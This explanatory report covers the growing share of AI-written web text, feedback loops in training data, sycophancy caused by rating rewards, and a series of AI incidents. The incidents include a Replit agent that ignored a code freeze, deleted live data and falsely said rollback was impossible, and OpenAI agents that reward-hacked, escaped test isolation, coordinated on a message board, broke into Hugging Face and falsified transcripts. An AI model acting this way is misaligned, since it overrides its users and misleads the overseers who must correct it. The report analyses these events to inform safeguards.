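If a detector flags 10% of pages, wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages and misses 20% of model-written ones, the true share of model-written pages is 9/79, or about 11%. Researchers can estimate the false-positive rate using pages from before ChatGPT, because people wrote nearly all of them. The false-negative rate is harder to estimate, because models change and people edit model output.

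| Study | Sample | Detector | False positives | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, from 71 Common Crawl snapshots | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English | Corrected in the estimate | 24% of all pages |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages from 49 Common Crawl snapshots | Open Pangram | About 1% | 10% of all pages, 35% of dated pages published since ChatGPT |
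| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites in 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive | Pangram v3 | Close to zero, judging by results from before ChatGPT | 35% of new websites |
| Graphite | 55,400 dated English articles from Common Crawl | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 1.4% to 1.8% | 50% of new articles |

Common Crawl is a non-profit that copies billions of web pages roughly once a month, and many developers train models on its archive. Open Pangram is a language model fine-tuned to score text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). The Pew team counted any page that scored at least 0.2. Binoculars instead compares how predictable a text is to two related language models.

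Model-written text makes up a larger share of new material than of the whole web because the web still contains many old pages. Graphite's sample also consisted only of pages marked up as articles, which companies often publish to attract visitors from search engines. The estimates also depend on the detector. Graphite's earlier study used one detector with a false-positive rate of 4.2%, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), and its estimates were 3.3 percentage points higher on average. Graphite tested for false negatives on articles written entirely by models, so the results do not show how many edited drafts the detectors would miss.

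The difference between 24% and 10% is harder to explain, because both studies used Common Crawl and the same main detector. The gap is wider for English pages alone, where Visokay and colleagues' estimate is 33%. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and 58% of all captured pages passed their checks. If the same proportion of English pages passed, and the excluded pages contained no AI text, the 33% would fall to about 19% of all English pages. Pew's detector would still have to miss about half of the AI text to produce 10%. Visokay and colleagues point out that Pew did not correct for detector errors, but neither study explains the whole gap.

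Visokay and colleagues' correction is also imperfect. Their corrected estimates of the share of AI text still range from 0.8% to 4.9% for different parts of the web in 2019, when there was very little AI text. The increase of 21.7 percentage points since December 2021 is therefore more reliable than the total of 24%.

Detectors are less reliable for single pages than for totals. Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with a commercial version on 62,370 pages, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because both classed most pages as human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

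AI text is most common on sites with few links from important sites, such as those of small businesses and local organisations. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites with PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it. In August 2026, the share of AI text was 27.5% among the lowest-ranked 90% of sites and 11.6% among the very highest. It was 29.5% on .com addresses but only about 6% on .edu and .gov ones. A developer who prefers well-linked sites would therefore collect less AI text, but also fewer of the rare facts that only small sites mention.

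Graphite found that the share of articles written by AI had been stable since early 2025. But Visokay and colleagues found that the AI-written share of all pages had grown faster since January 2025 (8.1 percentage points a year) than in the previous two years (4.6). If half of all new pages were AI-written, that share would approach 50% at a slowing rate. The faster growth may mean that models are writing more pages other than articles, or that site owners are using them to rewrite old pages.

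None of these percentages is a rate of false statements. Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about the effects of AI text and found evidence for only two, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Web text became more similar in meaning and more cheerful as the share of AI text rose, but the team found no statistically significant fall in factual accuracy.

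### From a web page to a training set

Developers filter web archives before training, so a page in Common Crawl may never reach a model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested this with pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI companies' crawlers in a maze of meaningless text. The researchers searched two monthly portions of FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl. The original crawls had captured 36 maze pages, and one remained in FineWeb's 443 million documents. FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with 98.5% confidence, although its text included "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population".

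One page in 36 is close to the 3% the researchers expected from their reconstruction of the filters. But most AI text is fluent, so the same filters would probably remove much less of it. The researchers also found that text from published poisoning attacks passed at nearly the same rate as similar clean text. The share of AI text in a filtered dataset could therefore be higher or lower than the 10% or 24% measured on the web.

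Developers also add synthetic text to training data on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) studies datasets in which a model rewrites web pages in other forms, such as tutorials. One configuration produced more than 10.5 million documents. A developer who generates text this way knows which documents a model wrote and can keep the originals.

### Fictional experts with real identifiers

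Recurring names can also reveal that a model wrote a text. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked models to invent experts and found that they kept choosing the same names. One version of Claude used "Elena Vasquez" in about two-thirds of 30 answers. The researchers then searched for these names online and found Elena Vasquez presented as a volcano expert, a clinic staff member and a co-author of scientific papers.

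Researchers found 1,655 records attributed to two journals on Zenodo, an open research archive operated by the physics laboratory CERN. Neither journal appears in Crossref, a large register of scholarly publications. The records had publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the server registered 99% of them in March and April 2026. Each had a DOI, a permanent identifier that other databases can collect automatically.

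The false dates are strong evidence of fraud, but it is less certain that a model wrote every paper. Brzozowski and Chung searched by journal title and did not run a detector on the texts. The most frequent author, Elena Vasquez, had 77 papers, less than 5% of the total. The search targeted suspicious records, so it does not show what share of scientific papers models have written.

An earlier experiment by Brzozowski and others shows that a model can learn such a name from another model. Models fine-tuned on Claude's writing about five unrelated subjects kept producing the name "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", because Claude had used it as its default name for an expert. Nobody has shown that this happened with react-codeshift, and the models in the experiment were trained on a concentrated set of Claude's writing, not on a large web archive.

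### An error that began with a scanner

Models also repeat errors that did not start with a model, such as the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which had appeared in 22 scientific papers by April 2025. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces it to two articles from the 1950s. Scanning software had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase appeared again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot.

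Snoswell and colleagues asked several models to complete extracts from the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the false phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still repeated it. The researchers think GPT-3 learned it from Common Crawl, although they could not inspect the training data.

This case shows that a rare error can persist across several models, but it does not establish a feedback loop. Each model may have learned the phrase from the same old scans. To show a loop, researchers would need evidence that a later model learned the phrase partly from papers written with an earlier one. Filtering out text that contains the phrase would also remove articles that explain the error.

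Human writing about a model can complicate the evidence in the same way. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) asked 12 models to write as Sydney, the persona of an early Microsoft chatbot. Later models can learn about Sydney from its preserved conversations and from the many things people wrote about it, so their version may differ from the original.

### Ratings that rewarded flattery

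Feedback can also pass from users to a model without reaching the public web. Hillel and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit ratings, but ordinary ratings can also cause problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

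In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A simplified version with two signals is

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × user score

where w is the weight given to ratings. Suppose an honest answer has a main score of 0.9 and a user score of 0.6, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.95. With no weight on ratings, the honest answer wins by 0.9 to 0.7. With equal weights, the flattering one wins by 0.825 to 0.75. In this example, the training starts to favour flattery once w exceeds about 36%. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

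OpenAI believes the ratings helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also included changes involving memory and newer data, and the company says the combination may have caused the problem. It did not publish an experiment that separated these causes.

OpenAI's automatic tests gave good results, but none of those used to approve the release measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but the trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault that users rewarded. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

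OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored an earlier version of the model. It also said it would add tests for flattery, treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A test for flattery would help prevent the same failure, but would not detect a different habit that users like.

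### How goblins entered the training data

A habit of using goblins and other creatures in metaphors spread through several of OpenAI's later models. The company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

Much of the increase came from an optional "Nerdy" personality. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI found that in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

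The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, where mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion as in answers with it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward made these metaphors more common, some of the model's answers became examples for later fine-tuning, and the next model learned the habit from them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins.

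This case is much closer to a data feedback loop than react-codeshift, because OpenAI found the words in the data it used to train a later model. It does not show how much of the habit came from reused answers. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. But its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have contributed. Training another version the same way but without the affected examples would separate the two effects.

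OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. For GPT-5.5, it also added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to avoid mentioning the creatures. The habit was fairly easy to investigate because "goblin" is a distinctive word. A tendency to recommend an unsafe coding method could spread through reused answers in the same way, but searching for one word might not find it.

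### Rising scores and the collapse forecast

Training on synthetic data has not prevented the best models from improving. OpenAI says that it fine-tunes its models partly on answers written by existing models, and its scores have continued to rise. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

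The result is strong evidence against the prediction that any use of synthetic data soon ruins a model. It is weaker evidence about the harsher loops in the experiments, because developers can keep their older data, and theory suggests that this prevents the worst losses. Developers also add computing power and improve their training methods, so a model could gain more from these changes than it loses from synthetic data. Nobody outside the companies can compare GPT-6 Astra with a version trained on human text alone.

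Leaked test questions could also raise scores. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* checked for this by looking for synthetic documents that shared ten consecutive words with a benchmark question. In the worst configuration, it flagged 5,991 documents, or 0.057%. This suggests that direct copying was rare, but the check could miss reworded questions, because the method has the model reword text.

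A broad index can also hide the loss of rare knowledge. If 1% of the questions in a test concern obscure facts, a model that can no longer answer any of them loses at most one percentage point. A small improvement in mathematics or coding could offset that loss.

Loss of variety is even harder to see in test scores, because most benchmarks grade each answer separately. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models from different organisations to write 20,000 stories, using simple requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Half contained a lighthouse, and about a quarter contained someone called Elias, a name 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary novels. A grader who read only one of these stories might give it full marks without knowing how many others were like it.

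Hamilton and Mimno looked for the cause in the public training data of one of the models, OLMo 3. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contained any of the 11 words. These words were more common in the preference training and reinforcement learning data than in the supervised fine-tuning data. Most of the stories came from datasets derived from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, so models probably wrote many of them. The researchers suspect that training favours these stories because they avoid adult content and copyrighted characters, but did not test this. Their results show that a small part of the training data can have a very large effect on a model's output, so the total share of synthetic text is a poor predictor of how much variety a model will lose.

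## Incident reports of fabricated results and unforeseen actions

Incident reports usually come from the victim or from the company whose system caused the harm. They mostly describe harm that somebody noticed quickly, such as a deleted database or a court filing that cites nonexistent cases. Errors in web text, by contrast, spread slowly and often go unnoticed.

### A deleted database and a false account of the damage

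In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission. According to SaaStr, he repeated this eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept changing code anyway. After some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that destroyed live business data.

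The agent then said that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback to an earlier version would not work. Both statements were false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). SaaStr says the false claim about rollback nearly prevented the recovery, so it could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. The AI Incident Database also lists fabricated test results and fake data among the reported problems.

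Nothing enforced the freeze except the wording of the instructions, and Replit used the same database for testing and for the live application. The company responded by separating the test and live databases and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. Lemkin could have checked the agent's answer against Replit's documentation, which, as The Stack pointed out, described the rollback feature.

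Accounts of the harm differ. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin considered the application a demonstration, although it held real data, and said he lost about 100 hours of work. An AI-generated note in the OECD's incident monitor describes "permanent data loss" (OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025)), but the data was not permanently lost, so a count of permanent losses based on that monitor would wrongly include this incident.

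It is also unclear why the agent gave the wrong answer. A model can produce "rollback is impossible" just because it is a plausible thing to write after a deletion, though some accounts call the answer deception or a cover-up.

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes a similar case from 2026 involving a newer model. With a single request to a hosting service, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of Crane's company, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, but the company eventually recovered the data.

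Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published the answer as a written confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details from the chatbot. The model generated its explanation after the event, like any other text, so it may be no more accurate than the Replit agent's statement about rollback. The hosting service's record of the request is much better evidence.

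### False vulnerability reports at curl

Model output can also waste the time of people who never chose to use a model. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has billions of installations and a small team of maintainers. Through its bug bounty, which began in 2019, the project confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000.

In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (January 2026), Stenberg, curl's lead developer, explains why he closed the bounty. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Many reports described flaws that a model had made up. In one week of December 2025, the team received twelve reports through the bounty platform HackerOne and confirmed none, according to a weekly email from Stenberg.

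A person can generate a long, convincing report in minutes, while an expert may need hours to disprove it. The Linux news site LWN reports that Stenberg required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. The senders mostly wanted money, but anyone who wanted to keep a security team busy could use the same method.

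Besides hallucination, Stenberg blames poor work by humans and people who exaggerate minor faults. The rise in reports to curl was unusual, since HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise for Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid rewards.

curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. It also left HackerOne but returned on 1 March, still without rewards. The reports it received from then on were much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the figures for that spring, and Stenberg's later posts also cover an automated scan by Anthropic.

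| Period | Reports confirmed as vulnerabilities | Number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Above 15% | Less than half the 2025 rate |
| 2025 | Below 5% | More than double the earlier rate |
| March and April 2026 | 15% to 16% | About double the 2025 rate |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 11% | 45 at once |

The end of the rewards coincided with the arrival of better models, and either could have improved the reports. When someone asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that "the tooling changed". In a poll he calls unscientific, maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend. This supports his answer, because the end of curl's bounty cannot explain better reports elsewhere. Ending the rewards may also have helped curl.

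By autumn 2026, Stenberg wrote that invented reports were practically gone, even though every recent report involved AI. The problem now is the number of accurate reports. In July the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month to recover, and since 26 October it has handled minor vulnerabilities in public so that more people can help.

The scan by Anthropic shows how the errors have changed. The maintainers judged 5 of its 45 claimed vulnerabilities to be real vulnerabilities and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all. The last had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 91% of the findings identified a genuine fault, but the scan greatly overstated how many of them mattered for security. (The team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.)

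### Invented citations in court

Many people have since made the same mistake as the New York lawyer in the 2023 workshop's example. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with this mistake. It listed 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill.

The lawyers skipped a simple check, since anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation. The harm falls on other people as well as the lawyer. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* reports a New York judge's warning that invented cases waste the court's and the opposing party's time and money, and may damage the reputation of judges falsely named as their authors. Some of the lawyers still win because the rest of their argument is sound.

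Cases enter the database through court decisions. According to Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, an accusation by the other side is not enough. A court must have found, or at least implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material. He makes an exception for some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgement call. The number of cases therefore depends on several things besides how often models invent citations:

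cases listed = filings × share with invented material × share that courts discuss × share that reach Charlotin

The database held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Since then, it has roughly tripled in just over nine months, with about five new entries a day. The count would triple without any change in the models if twice as many filings contained invented material and courts became 50% more likely to discuss it. Some new entries may also concern older decisions.

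Nobody knows how many court filings contain invented citations that no court has mentioned. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and others, which found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. But that rate is per answer in a test, not per filing, and a careful lawyer would remove many of those errors before filing.

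### Attackers misled by their own model

Fabricated results can also hinder attackers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that spies it linked to China had used its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. These included when to start an attack and whether to use stolen credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack*.

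Claude often overstated its findings. It reported passwords and other credentials that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check every claimed result, and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Despite the obstacle, the campaign gained access to some of its targets. Attackers can also check many results easily. Trying a password takes seconds and shows clearly whether it works, whereas curl's maintainers might need hours to disprove one report. Hallucination therefore offers little protection when attackers can test their results. It may offer even less now, since the invented reports that curl used to receive have almost disappeared. Stenberg points out that criminals can find real flaws with the same tools.

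Outsiders have questioned how far to trust Anthropic's account. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that AI companies may benefit if defenders conclude that they need AI too. Anthropic's passage on fabrication is more credible because it makes Claude look less capable, but it also makes the attack sound less alarming. Anthropic says the model "frequently" overstated its findings and "occasionally" fabricated data, but these terms don't specify a rate.

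### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether several of its models could exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They bypassed both restrictions, communicated through an internal service meant for something else, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of servers there and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

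OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

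METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had already found a way to produce the required answers by cheating, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

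Earlier reports described a simpler motive. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August account still lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver, so the two investigations differ in emphasis.

OpenAI ran these tests without its software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and without protections that it uses in its products. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when the researchers used ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often the same models would misbehave in ordinary use.

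People also missed warnings. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know about the board or understand its importance. Staff repaired the service and restarted the tests, and the agents built a new board within hours. OpenAI's security alerts detected the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

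### Whether "unpredictable" is the right word

The cheating was foreseeable. Reward hacking has a long history, and OpenAI's account includes the well-known example of a program meant to win a boat race that circled to collect points instead. OpenAI also found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says may have contributed to the incident.

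The test gave agents a further incentive to cheat. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and stopping would not have earned them a better score.

The cooperation was harder to foresee. Agents with different tasks divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to collect information for the others. OpenAI suspects this began with training that let agents work together. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls the incident "absolutely wild" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The exact route was also unforeseen, because it depended on software flaws that nobody had reported.

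The attempt to cheat was therefore predictable, but the route the models took and some of their cooperation were not. Without knowing which flaw an agent will find, a developer can still isolate it, monitor it and give it a way to report that a task is impossible. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment, meaning the models' pursuit of the intended goals, as of security.

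The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved that monitoring during the investigation, using what it had learned about this behaviour, and does not report a false alarm rate. If the system also raised a hundred false alarms a day, the team might not have acted on the real alert.

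The usual reasoning about rare failures treats runs as independent, an assumption that is also weaker when agents can communicate. Suppose one agent in 10,000 finds a way out of its isolated environment. A test with 100 agents has a 1% chance of including such an agent, while a test with 20,000 has an 86% chance. If the agents can communicate, one that gets out can help many others do the same. Small tests of single agents would miss this risk almost entirely.

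Some agents read the board and declined to take part, writing that the activity was unethical, and at least one deliberately disrupted the transfer of private data. In another case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code but continued after a different agent posted "GO".

### How incidents enter the record

One well-documented incident proves that harm can happen in a particular way. To work out how often such harm happens, researchers also need to know how many times people used similar systems without harm and how many failures never became public.

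| Source | How an incident gets in | What it probably misses |
|---|---|---|
| News reports of deleted data | The owner makes it public | Losses that owners hide or quietly repair |
| Charlotin's database | A court discusses the invented material | Citations that nobody checked |
| Anthropic's report on the spies | The company detects misuse and publishes it | Undetected misuse and attacks with other companies' models |
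| Reports on Hugging Face | The victim discloses a break-in and OpenAI traces it | Failed attempts and incidents that stay inside a company |

Dramatic failures get more publicity than minor ones. Lemkin ran an online community and could post the agent's strange answers to a large audience, while a developer who restored a backup in ten minutes would have had little reason to tell anyone. Publicised incidents are still useful for finding missing safeguards, but they make the typical failure look worse than it is.

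Companies that report on themselves also control much of the evidence. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some decisions about the report.

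METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, in an attempt to mislead the scorer. An investigator who relies only on an agent's transcript may therefore repeat a false account, much as Lemkin first accepted the Replit agent's statement about rollback. Investigators can check the transcript against records that the agent cannot alter, such as those kept by a separate server.

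METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. They could also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would test whether rewarded cheating caused the break-in. OpenAI's evidence suggests that it did, but does not prove it.

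curl's figures avoid part of the selection problem because the team counts every report it receives, including the worthless ones. AI companies could produce similar figures for their agents by publishing the number of runs they monitored, the number that broke a rule and the number that caused harm. The UK AI Security Institute's tests already give rates for unrequested attacks, but only in simulated networks.
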